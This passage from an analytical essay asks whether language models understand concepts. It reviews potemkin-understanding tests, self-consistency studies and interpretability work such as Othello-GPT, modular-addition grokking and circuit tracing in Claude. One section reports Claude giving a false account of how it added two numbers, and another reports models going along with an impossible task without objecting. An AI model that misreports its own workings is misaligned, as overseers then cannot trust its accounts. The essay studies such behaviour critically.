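if *f* ∈ F_h and *f*(*x*) = *f**(*x*) for every *x* in S, then *f* = *f**

A person who gets the keystone right must therefore have the correct interpretation, but a model might not if it can have interpretations that no person would have.

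Suppose an examiner has ten poems and people have only three ideas of what a haiku is. Some have the correct idea, some think it has lines of five, eight and five syllables, and some think any three short lines will do. One poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is enough to identify the people with the correct idea, because only they will reject it. But there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to sort ten poems into haiku and non-haiku. If a model might sort them in any of these ways, its rejection of that one poem leaves 512 possibilities, only one of which is correct.

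This is a precise version of the objection that the argument from coherence generalises from human speakers. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term *potemkin understanding* for cases where a model gets a keystone right but misapplies the concept. The name refers to the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply posted on LessWrong, objects that the assumption about people is obviously wrong, since students can pass exams by memorising definitions and standard problems without deep understanding. This is a fair criticism of treating a correct definition as sufficient evidence of understanding. But it offers only limited help to defenders of language models, because it makes a correct definition weaker evidence of understanding in people and models alike.

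### Correct definitions and wrong uses

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first defined a concept and then used it in three ways. The *potemkin rate* is the proportion of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly. One use was classification, where guessing would be right half the time, so the researchers doubled the proportion for that task. A rate of 1 would then mean the model did no better than guessing.

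| Task | What the model had to do | Wrong answers | Potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Explain the concept | 6% | Not applicable |
| Classify | Decide whether an example fits the concept | About 27% | 0.55 |
| Generate | Write an example that meets certain constraints | 40% | 0.40 |
| Edit | Change or complete an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% | 0.40 |

A rate of 0.55 means that models got nearly three-quarters of the classifications right, not that they got more than half wrong. That is much better than guessing but much worse than one would expect from their definitions.

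In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to write text that followed the scheme, its words didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked about the result, it seemed to recognise the mistake. They say no person would give this combination of answers.

A person in a hurry might also choose a word that doesn't rhyme. Models process tokens, which don't directly encode how words sound, and a model that answers at once has to commit to a word before it can check the rhyme. If lack of time were the problem, a reasoning model should do better, because it can try out words before it answers. But DeepSeek-R1, which reasons this way, did not consistently do better than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. Its potemkin rate was lower for classifying (0.47 versus 0.57), similar for generating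 (0.39 versus 0.38) and higher for editing (0.52 versus 0.36). Lack of time therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the failures, even if it explains some bad rhymes.

A more serious problem is that nobody gave people the same tasks, some of which were hard. In the tasks on biases, models had to classify posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists supplied the correct labels. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy could easily miss it in a stranger's account of a quarrel. The researchers show examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they don't know how often people would make other mistakes. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether 27% is unusually high.

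Mancoridis and colleagues also made the keystone harder, by requiring several correct classifications as well as a definition, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then got ten more questions right. This standard is strict, because a model that was right 95% of the time would meet it with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) goes further, concluding from this kind of failure that models can explain principles perfectly but have no mechanism by which the explanation could guide what they do. The potemkin results don't support this stronger conclusion, because the models applied the concepts correctly most of the time and something must explain why.

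The results show that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can use the concept. The experiment tested 7 models on 32 concepts, and the models gave correct definitions in 94.2% of the 224 combinations. Suppose, for illustration, that the models could use the concept in half of these cases. Even if they defined it correctly in all of that half, they must also have defined it correctly in at least 88.4% of the other half to reach 94.2% overall. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1 / 0.884 ≈ 1.13, so a correct definition would raise a 20% credence in understanding to at most 22%.

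This result shows that a model can define a concept well without being able to use it. It is only weak evidence against Hinton's claim, because definitions are short and common in training text.

### Models that disagree with themselves

Mancoridis and colleagues also developed a test that needs no human graders. A model that has answered a benchmark question correctly writes related questions, answers them and grades its own answers. It also writes some slightly wrong answers on purpose, so that it can't do well by approving everything. In one example, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but graded that answer as wrong.

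Across nine models, the potemkin rate on this test was 0.62, which means that the grade was not the expected one about 31% of the time. The researchers describe this as a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. But it is only a lower bound if every slip counts as a misunderstanding. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time and grades correctly 90% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent. Its grades will be as expected in

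0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of cases. That gives a potemkin rate of 0.36, exactly what Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored, and few teachers would say that a pupil who is right nine times out of ten doesn't understand the subject.

In a simpler test, researchers ask a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, and later ask it which one it produced. OpenAI's o3-mini rarely contradicted itself on this test, with an incoherence score of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is guessing, yet its potemkin rate on the grading test was 0.66. GPT-4o had a much higher incoherence score, 0.64, but a lower potemkin rate, 0.46. If both tests measured a single lack of understanding, they should have ranked the models more similarly.

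Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, repeated this kind of test on ten models, the newest of them from late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 491 concepts and 12 tests. To allow for guessing, they calculated

adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

so that 0 means guessing and 1 means that a model always agrees with itself. On average, the models scored 0.89 at recognising their own valid examples of a concept and 0.67 at recognising their own invalid ones. The mean of these is 0.78. On the scale of the 2025 study this is an incoherence score of 0.22, which was also the average in that study. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, so the match is partly luck, but it is hard to find much sign of improvement in it.

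The worst result was −0.08, on a test in which a model had to write a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judge whether the reasoning was incomplete. This score is weak evidence that models can't notice gaps in an argument, because the prompt's sample of incomplete reasoning is actually complete. In the sample, the reasoning is that 11 is the only prime among 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that one would also have to check 5, but every composite number up to 12 is divisible by 2 or 3. A model that imitated the sample and then correctly judged its own reasoning to be complete would count as inconsistent.

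The researchers also compared the models' consistency with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Their most surprising finding was that more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after an adjustment for scores on medical exam questions. An increase of 0.1 in consistency went with roughly 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The link appeared only between models, not between concepts within a model, and it became much weaker when the researchers left out the test of incomplete reasoning. Consistency clearly doesn't guarantee correctness, since a person with a firm misconception also gives consistent answers, but it would be rash to conclude that consistency makes models worse.

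Some failures of this kind may reflect a tendency to comply with requests. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, give the right answer and explain why they might fail. Nearly all of them wrote factual questions that they could clearly answer. None objected that the task was impossible, though a model that can supply the right answer should also be able to choose it. A person might point out the problem, but a model trained to follow instructions might produce a coherent reply whether or not it could recognize the problem, so the reply is weak evidence for or against understanding.

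### Coherent explanations of the wrong cause

People often take a good explanation of why something worked as a sign that the speaker understands it. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested this assumption in two technical areas where the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In repeated rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 received measurements, proposed a cause for the current problem, chose a change and saw the result. He separately scored how often the changes helped and how often the measurements moved as the explanations predicted.

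The first area was compiler optimisation, or adjusting how a computer translates a program to make the program run faster. The model had 12 possible changes to choose from and some indirect measurements of the processor's activity. The second was hyperparameter tuning, or adjusting the settings used to train a neural network. Here the model had 24 possible changes and direct measurements of the training, such as the network's error.

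| Area | Successful changes | Explanations that matched the measurements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimisation | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

According to the model's explanation, its changes to one program would reduce cache misses, which happen when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so the improvement must have had another cause. In the tuning experiment, the model correctly attributed the network's instability to a new training method. Its fix was to limit the size of each adjustment, but the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

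The gap between the two areas is 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 33.1 to 91.3, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size. The study has a single author and covers only two areas, which also differ in how many changes are possible and in how much advice about them the training text contains. Chacón Sartori acknowledges this and claims only to have shown that such a reversal can happen.

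The compiler result may also exaggerate how often the explanations were wrong. An explanation counted as correct only if the relevant measurement moved, and the measurements in that area were coarse, so a correct explanation could fail the test. He estimates that the explanation scores could be off by 10 to 15 points, which would shrink the gap in the compiler experiment but not remove it.

He concludes that the model's actions didn't properly follow from its explanations, but the averages alone can't establish this. Changes succeeded in 72% of rounds and explanations matched in 41%, so both could have happened together in anywhere from 13% to 41% of rounds. If it was 41%, every round with a matching explanation also had a successful change, which would fit the view that the explanations guided the actions. Deciding between these possibilities would take a round-by-round comparison, or an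 experiment that altered the explanation and checked whether the action changed.

People also make successful changes for the wrong reasons. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people give plausible explanations for their choices that don't match what influenced them. And a doctor may correctly diagnose a disease that she can't cure. Chacón Sartori replies that the doctor knows her limits and can refer the patient to someone else, whereas the model's recommendations are just as confident when it is about to fail. That would be an important difference, but his experiments had no human participants for comparison.

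*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) provides more evidence that a correct answer can rest on the wrong idea. When models found a rule that solved a text version of an abstract puzzle, about 30% of the time it wasn't the rule the puzzle was meant to test. For puzzles about which object lies on top of another, the figure was about 71%, and the models often relied on features such as how densely filled a shape was. An unintended rule can still be a good one, but a rule about density will probably fail on a new puzzle about depth.

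Chacón Sartori assumed coherence was constant rather than measuring it, because the required format made the model set out its reasoning step by step in every round. If he is right, coherence didn't help distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones, so its likelihood ratio was 1. How directly the model could observe what it was explaining was a better guide. The wrong explanations also show that a model can explain a particular event coherently without understanding it. They leave open whether the model understood compilers in general, though its 72% success rate suggests that it had learned something useful about them.

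### Coherence over longer stretches

The number of possible contradictions in a text grows faster than its length, because any two statements might conflict. Ten statements form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 1,000 form 499,500. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of conflicting, there would be on average about 0.005 contradictions among ten statements, 0.5 among 100, and 50 among 1,000. A writer who only makes each sentence fit the few before it does nothing to avoid contradicting something many pages back. Coherence across a long text should therefore be much better evidence of understanding than coherence within a paragraph.

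Chacón Sartori tested whether a longer record of its own attempts helped Claude Opus 4.5 with compiler optimisation. When the model could refer to the last five rounds, 33.3% of its changes succeeded, compared with 20% when it could refer to the last ten. He concludes that models don't really learn from accumulated feedback. But the results varied widely between programs, with the success rate falling from 50% to 0% on one and rising from 0% to 40% on another. Both averages are also far below the 72% in his main experiment, and he doesn't explain why. These results are too little evidence for a general claim about how models handle long tasks.

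*The Mirror Loop* (2025) argues that when a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer, each version becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate. If so, a long, careful-looking revision would make readers more confident for no good reason. But West and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models found and corrected mistakes in their own writing. Revision probably improves accuracy when the model can recognise its mistake, and otherwise mostly improves the style.

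A contradiction in a long conversation is weaker evidence against understanding than one in a short answer. People who understand a novel still forget what colour the butler's coat was in chapter two, and a model may lose track of an early detail because the conversation has outgrown the amount of text it can process at once. Experimenters can test for this by giving the model a list of the facts established so far. If the contradictions disappear, the problem was memory. If the model still contradicts the list, for example by giving a suspect an alibi that the list rules out, forgetting can't be the explanation.

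In the Apple experiments, a model that made long runs of correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi soon went wrong in River Crossing, which was probably less familiar. A long answer to a familiar problem may therefore be weaker evidence of understanding than a short answer to an unfamiliar one. A good test of a long text would change something that the rest depends on. For example, a tester could move the murder in a detective story from midnight to noon and ask the model to revise the book. A system that only keeps neighbouring sentences consistent would change the time of the murder but leave the alibis as they were.

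## What has been found inside the models

A model that corrects every alibi after the murder moves to noon has passed a hard test, but its answer doesn't show how. It might have kept track of where each suspect was at noon, or used shortcuts that happened to suit this plot. If the novel is famous, it might have recalled something similar from its training text. These methods would give different results on some other revision. Nobody can test every revision, but researchers can examine the numbers inside the model. Their findings are evidence about how the model will do on new cases, and on a model-based account of understanding they also matter in their own right.

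Language models are easier to examine than brains because researchers can record every number in a model, rerun the same text, and change any number to see what happens. Working out what the numbers mean is harder. The field that attempts this is called mechanistic interpretability, and Keller and Eisenmann judge that its methods are still far from explaining everything language models can do.

### Reading and changing internal states

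The vectors that pass through a model's layers are its internal states. Many researchers assume that a property such as "this passage is about a bridge" corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and they call such a direction a *feature*. One way to look for it is to train a *linear probe*, a small separate program. The researchers give the probe the model's states for many labelled examples, and training chooses weights **w** and a number *b* so that

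**w** · **x** + *b*

is positive when the state **x** comes from an example with the property, and negative otherwise. Suppose a state had only two numbers, and training gave **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. The state (3, 1) would score 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe would report that the property is present. The state (1, 3) would score −2, so it would report that the property is absent.

If a probe works on new examples, the information is somewhere in the state, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers *intervene* by changing the state and checking whether the model's output changes as expected.

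Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. Only that bridge activated it most strongly, so it wasn't a general feature for landmarks. The researchers then fixed its activity at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model now wrote "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of replying that it was an AI without one. The feature clearly affects what the model writes, though such an extreme setting is weaker evidence about what the feature does at normal strength.

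### The Othello board

The best-known evidence of a world model comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change many squares, so a list of moves such as C5 and D3 doesn't directly show who holds which square.

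In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a network similar to GPT-2, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They gave it neither the rules nor any picture of the board. It still reliably produced legal moves, even in games from a quarter of the game tree that the researchers had left out of training.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's internal state. Linear probes made many mistakes, but probes that were small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7%. When the researchers changed the colour of a disc in the internal state, Othello-GPT produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is strong evidence that the model was using its representation of the board to produce moves.

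Neel Nanda and colleagues later found why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white, so a direction that means "black" on one turn means "white" on the next. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were almost perfectly accurate. This suggests that Li's more complex probes were partly computing the colour themselves, by combining "mine" with whose turn it was.

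Later work showed that Othello-GPT uses a collection of shortcuts as well as its representation of the board. Nanda's team noticed that the network seemed to rely less on this representation near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough when few empty squares remain. In 2024 other researchers found many such rules. One updates particular squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons track how far the game has progressed and favour edge squares late in the game.

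Othello-GPT is a good counterexample to the claim that training on prediction can only teach a network which tokens tend to follow which. It's much weaker evidence about how well language models represent the world, because an Othello board has only 64 squares, each in one of three states, and the players can see all of it. Text often describes situations in which some facts are hidden, as when characters in a detective novel lie.

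### Finding structure that the model doesn't use

A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. Li and colleagues found that the directions their probes learned for the 64 squares were arranged roughly like the board. But a weaker, more jumbled version of this pattern appeared when they trained probes on random transformations of the move lists, without using Othello-GPT. Some of the pattern may therefore come from the method. Beckmann and Queloz repeated the analysis with Nanda's linear probes and got a much clearer grid, but they acknowledge that they did not test whether the network relies on it.

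The same worry applies to *sparse autoencoders*, which were used to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal states from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. In 2025 Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. This can happen because passages about bridges contain different words from passages about cooking, and even a random network passes some of that difference on to its later layers.

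Beckmann and Queloz also consider a more philosophical doubt. A climate simulation may contain no variable for jet streams, yet a suitable classifier could find jet streams in its numbers, and nobody would conclude that the simulation understands them. They reply that Othello-GPT is different because linear probes can easily read the board from its internal state, and because changing that representation of the board changes the model's moves. The second reason is much stronger, since information can be easy to read without affecting what the model does.

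Because of these problems, a successful probe is weak evidence on its own, and researchers should check whether it would succeed equally well on an untrained network. The problems don't undermine the main Othello finding, which rests on interventions.

### From memorised answers to a general method

Nanda and colleagues also studied a small network whose method they could work out almost completely. They trained it on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which is 13 more than a full turn, so the answer is 13. The researchers kept some of the 113² = 12,769 possible problems out of the training set as a test.

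The network soon got every training problem right but did badly on the test problems. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its test score rose to nearly 100%. Its answers to the training problems stayed the same, so a person who had tried only those problems would not have noticed that it had switched from recalling the answers to calculating them.

The network treats each number as an angle. If *A* and *B* are the angles for the two numbers, it adds them using rules from trigonometry such as

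cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score based on

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

which is highest when *c* is correct. The number *k* sets how quickly the angles go round the circle. With *k* = 1, neighbouring answers get almost the same score. A larger *k* separates neighbours but gives high scores to some answers further away. Adding the scores for different values of *k* solves both problems, as the table shows for 55 + 71 with two values chosen for illustration.

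| Possible answer | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The network combined five values of *k*. This method differs from the addition taught in school, but it works for every pair of numbers, including pairs the network never trained on.

The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different stages of training. They measured how well the network did from memory by switching off the parts for the trigonometric method, and tested the method alone by switching off everything else. The method had formed before the test score peaked. Memorised answers delayed the peak, which is the interference Millière and Rathkopf describe. They also cite work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that even a fully trained network can run several methods for modular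 addition at once, some more general than others.

The memorised answers disappeared under a penalty for large weights, which the researchers had added to training. The penalty discouraged the network from keeping a long list of answers alongside a compact rule, and across the training runs the sudden improvement consistently appeared only with such a penalty. This small network shows that training can replace memorised answers with a general method, but it gives no reason to expect the same for every subject in a language model, which has far more room for memorised answers.

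### A rhyme chosen in advance

Anthropic's researchers have looked for similar methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in public use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a technique that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in a companion paper. They replaced parts of the model with a stand-in built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced which features affect which others for a given prompt. Because the stand-in is only approximate, they checked their conclusions by intervening on the original model.

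In one experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. The researchers had expected the model to reach the end of the line before picking a word that rhymed and made sense. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

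The researchers also inserted a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended the line with that word. In one poem, the line changed from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The intervention worked only at the line break, and it changed the structure of the whole line. So although the model outputs one token at a time, it can choose a token because of a word it will output several tokens later.

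This is evidence against the idea that language models only make each word fit the ones before it. But a single line is a short distance to plan ahead, and the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that they chose their examples from those successes. The experiments therefore show that such planning occurs but don't establish how often it does.

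### How a model added 36 and 59

The same model can add 36 and 59, and people on every side of the dispute about understanding can find something to like in how it does so. It doesn't add the units and carry the ten. Instead, it follows two paths at the same time:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
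2. The other path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The results combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

In a simplified version of this method, the answer is the number ending in 5 that is nearest to the estimate. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum, 95. An estimate of 92 would give 95, but an estimate of 89 would give 85. The real model has several estimates of different precision, but the example shows how two rough pieces of information can produce an exact answer.

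When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They traced the model's calculation again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The model had accurately described how schoolchildren add, but not how it had added. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

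Someone who credits the model with understanding addition can point out that it has a working procedure. It has stored something like the single-digit addition table that most people know by heart, rather than the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and it uses that table in very different situations. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, or 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998. A student who used the same arithmetic to do a sum and to date a journal volume would seem to know what addition is for.

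A critic could reply that combining an estimate with a memorised table is a pair of tricks, and that someone who understands addition knows *why* the last digit and the size together determine the answer. The experiment doesn't show that the model represents this reason. This objection is stronger than the complaint that the model doesn't add the way humans do, which would be mechanistic chauvinism. It can also be tested, because a model with only these tricks should start to fail on sums where its estimates are too rough, while a model with a general method should not.

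The model's false explanation should be judged separately from its ability to add. Its account of carrying is correct arithmetic, so it may be evidence that the model understands the school method, but it isn't evidence that the model understands its own workings. People in Nisbett and Wilson's study also gave wrong reasons for their own choices, and nobody concludes from this that they couldn't choose. Still, the explanation clearly illustrates why critics distrust coherence as evidence, because the model produced a coherent text by imitating human explanations, and the text would have read the same whatever the model had done.

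### Orbits without gravity

The networks for Othello and modular addition predict well because they represent what their data depend on. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, describe a network that predicts well without doing so. They trained it on the paths of planets, and its predictions of where the planets would go next were highly accurate. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

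*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance *r* between them.

To test how the network extrapolates, the researchers trained it further on a small amount of data for a new task, predicting forces. A network that had learned Newton's law from the orbits should then have predicted the other forces correctly. This one did not, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a law that made no physical sense.

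*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that the failure occurred even in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and that the reason was still unclear. It compares the difference to the one between Kepler, who described the shape of the planets' paths, and Newton, who explained it. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be next year, but they help much less in working out what would happen if a second star passed by.

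The result is a problem for Sutskever's claim that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He could reply that the network didn't predict well enough, since a perfect predictor would also have to be right about unusual systems where only the law gives the right answer. That may be right, but it limits the claim to an ideal predictor. The network could also have learned the law in a form that the extra training failed to bring out. But Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on tests of this kind also did better at new tasks that depended on the same underlying facts, so the tests seem to measure something useful.

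The contrast with Othello suggests when training will produce a world model. Legal moves in Othello depend on the whole board in ways that are hard to guess from the list of moves, so a network that didn't represent the board would make many mistakes. But a network can predict a planet's next position from its recent path with very few mistakes, even if it doesn't represent gravity. If this is right, how well a language model represents a subject should depend on how much that representation improves its predictions of text. For detective novels, the improvement may not be large.

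### Three levels and a mixture

Beckmann and Queloz organise findings like these into a theory. Like Chen and colleagues, they start from understanding as a matter of seeing connections, and they distinguish three levels:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does this for descriptions in different languages and for pictures.
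- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects things through facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and in some cases keeps track of how the facts change. Othello-GPT's board is their main example of a representation that changes as events do.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that explains them. Their example is the network that replaced its memorised sums with trigonometry.

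They add that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which good methods operate alongside crude ones. In one study, a part of a model handled the logical form of an argument correctly but was outweighed by parts that respond to the argument's content. The model was more likely to accept a valid argument about apples being fruits than an equally valid one about apples being "institutions". In another study, researchers removed weights that matter only for a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning was largely unaffected.

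Beckmann and Queloz rightly conclude from this mixture that we can't tell from a model's broadly successful behaviour whether the success comes from a unifying principle or from many shortcuts. They still think the mechanisms at the higher levels amount to a form of understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz's highest level is the most open to doubt. A pocket calculator also contains a general method for addition, and EQUATION gives one for falling objects, but few people would say that a calculator understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that an engineer built the method into the calculator, whereas the network learned its method from examples. That difference is real, but it concerns the network's history. If understanding depends on that history, the circuit alone isn't enough, and their account needs a requirement about how the circuit formed.

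Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which a model acquires in training, from "fluid" understanding, which would let it find a new principle while working on a problem. They wrote that language models typically do worse than people on the ARC puzzles, which test for fluid understanding. That claim is now out of date for the original version of the test, on which the ARC Prize Foundation has verified scores of about 98%. By Beckmann and Queloz's reasoning, though, someone would have to look inside the models to find out whether they solve the puzzles by finding principles.

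### Words the model doesn't write

A new method from Anthropic provides a way to look for the ideas a model is working with. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the model's state in one layer affects what it is likely to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

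Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the state in layer ℓ at token *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the state in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts to separate words that the model is generally ready to write from words that only fit one text. For a given state, the method produces a ranked list of words, which they call the Jacobian lens readout.

When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted to five. But the readout included "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other tests, the readout showed that the model had recognised a bug in code or identified what a protein does from its sequence.

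Gurnee and colleagues argue that these representations work like the *global workspace* that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain. According to that theory, many specialised processes run without our awareness, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once, so that we can report it and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the difference by contrasting keeping one's balance, which we can do without conscious thought, with planning a trip to the shops, which we can't. The researchers don't claim the model reproduces the brain's workspace in full, since the model lacks the loops through which the brain is thought to broadcast information. They also acknowledge that their method finds only ideas that correspond to a single token.

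In the experiment most relevant to coherence, researchers suppressed these representations. The model could still write fluently, make sense of its input and draw many simple inferences, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. This fits Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal and functional competence. Because the model writes fluently with or without these representations, fluent text is hardly any evidence that it used them. An answer that depends on several unwritten reasoning steps is much better evidence.

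The workspace may also help to explain the false report about 36 and 59. If a model can describe only what reaches its workspace, and the features for sums near 92 never reach it, the model would have to give the usual human explanation of addition instead. Nobody has established this, and the two studies examined different models.

The company that makes the model did this work, so outside checks matter. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on it as outside experts on the brain's global workspace. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the work was in progress, and the researchers changed their report partly in response.

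### What internal evidence can settle

These findings bear most directly on model-based accounts of understanding. The small network has the kind of internal structure these accounts require for modular addition, but the orbit network lacks it for gravity. Claude 3.5 Haiku has something in between for ordinary addition, and whether that is enough depends on whether the account requires a single unifying method. None of these findings supports a general claim that language models do or don't understand.

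On an ability-based account, whether a model understands still depends on its performance, but evidence about its internals can show what to test. For example, a tester who knows that a model adds by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit can try sums that are hard to estimate. Without that knowledge, the tester might try thousands of easy sums and conclude that the ability is general.

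Interpretability can't show whether a system has the right causal history, because networks with identical weights look the same regardless of how they got those weights. It also can't show that a structure is about one thing in particular, which Bender and Koller would say was their point. If Li's transcripts had come from people playing with coins and buttons instead of black and white discs, the lists of moves would have been the same, and so would everything inside Othello-GPT.

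Experience is harder to detect, since there is still no accepted way to measure it. Gurnee and colleagues say that some theories treat properties like those found in their study as signs of conscious access, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

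## Which error to guard against by default

Most people who talk to a chatbot can't look inside it, and researchers have examined the inner workings of only a few of its abilities. Users, doctors and officials still have to decide how to treat it. When the evidence is mixed, they fall back on a default, such as assuming it doesn't understand until somebody proves it does. Scientists who study animals have argued about the right default for more than a century.

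### Morgan's dog and de Waal's apes

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog had first lifted the latch by accident and learned from that, though a passer-by might have thought it understood latches. In 1894 Morgan proposed what psychologists now call *Morgan's Canon*. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this rule forbids explaining an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one is enough. For a language model, this would mean attributing a coherent answer to shallow association whenever that could have produced it.

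Most psychologists now read the Canon as a preference for simple explanations, but simplicity can be measured in several ways. The philosopher Elliott Sober has pointed out that the explanation with the fewest mental processes may need the most evolutionary changes. Crediting chimpanzees with humanlike causal learning means assuming an extra mental process in chimpanzees, but that process then need only have evolved once, in an ancestor they share with humans.

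Morgan had a different argument for his rule. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) write in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* that he assumed any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. On these assumptions, if the lower faculty already produces the behaviour, the behaviour is no reason to think the higher one evolved.

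Morgan's argument is tempting to apply to language models because training resembles evolution, but it doesn't justify expecting the cruder process in every neural network. The network that predicted orbits never learned Newton's law, perhaps because it could predict well without it. But the network trained on modular addition developed a general method even though memorised answers already worked well in training, apparently because the general method needed smaller weights.

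In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) named the opposite mistake *anthropodenial*, which is blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals, or to the animal-like characteristics of people. One of his examples is Binti Jua, a gorilla at a zoo near Chicago, who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into her enclosure and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that she acted from a confused maternal instinct, since people had raised her and taught her parental skills with a stuffed animal. De Waal replied that nobody would explain away a human rescuer's kindness by her upbringing, and that nobody had prepared Binti for this emergency.

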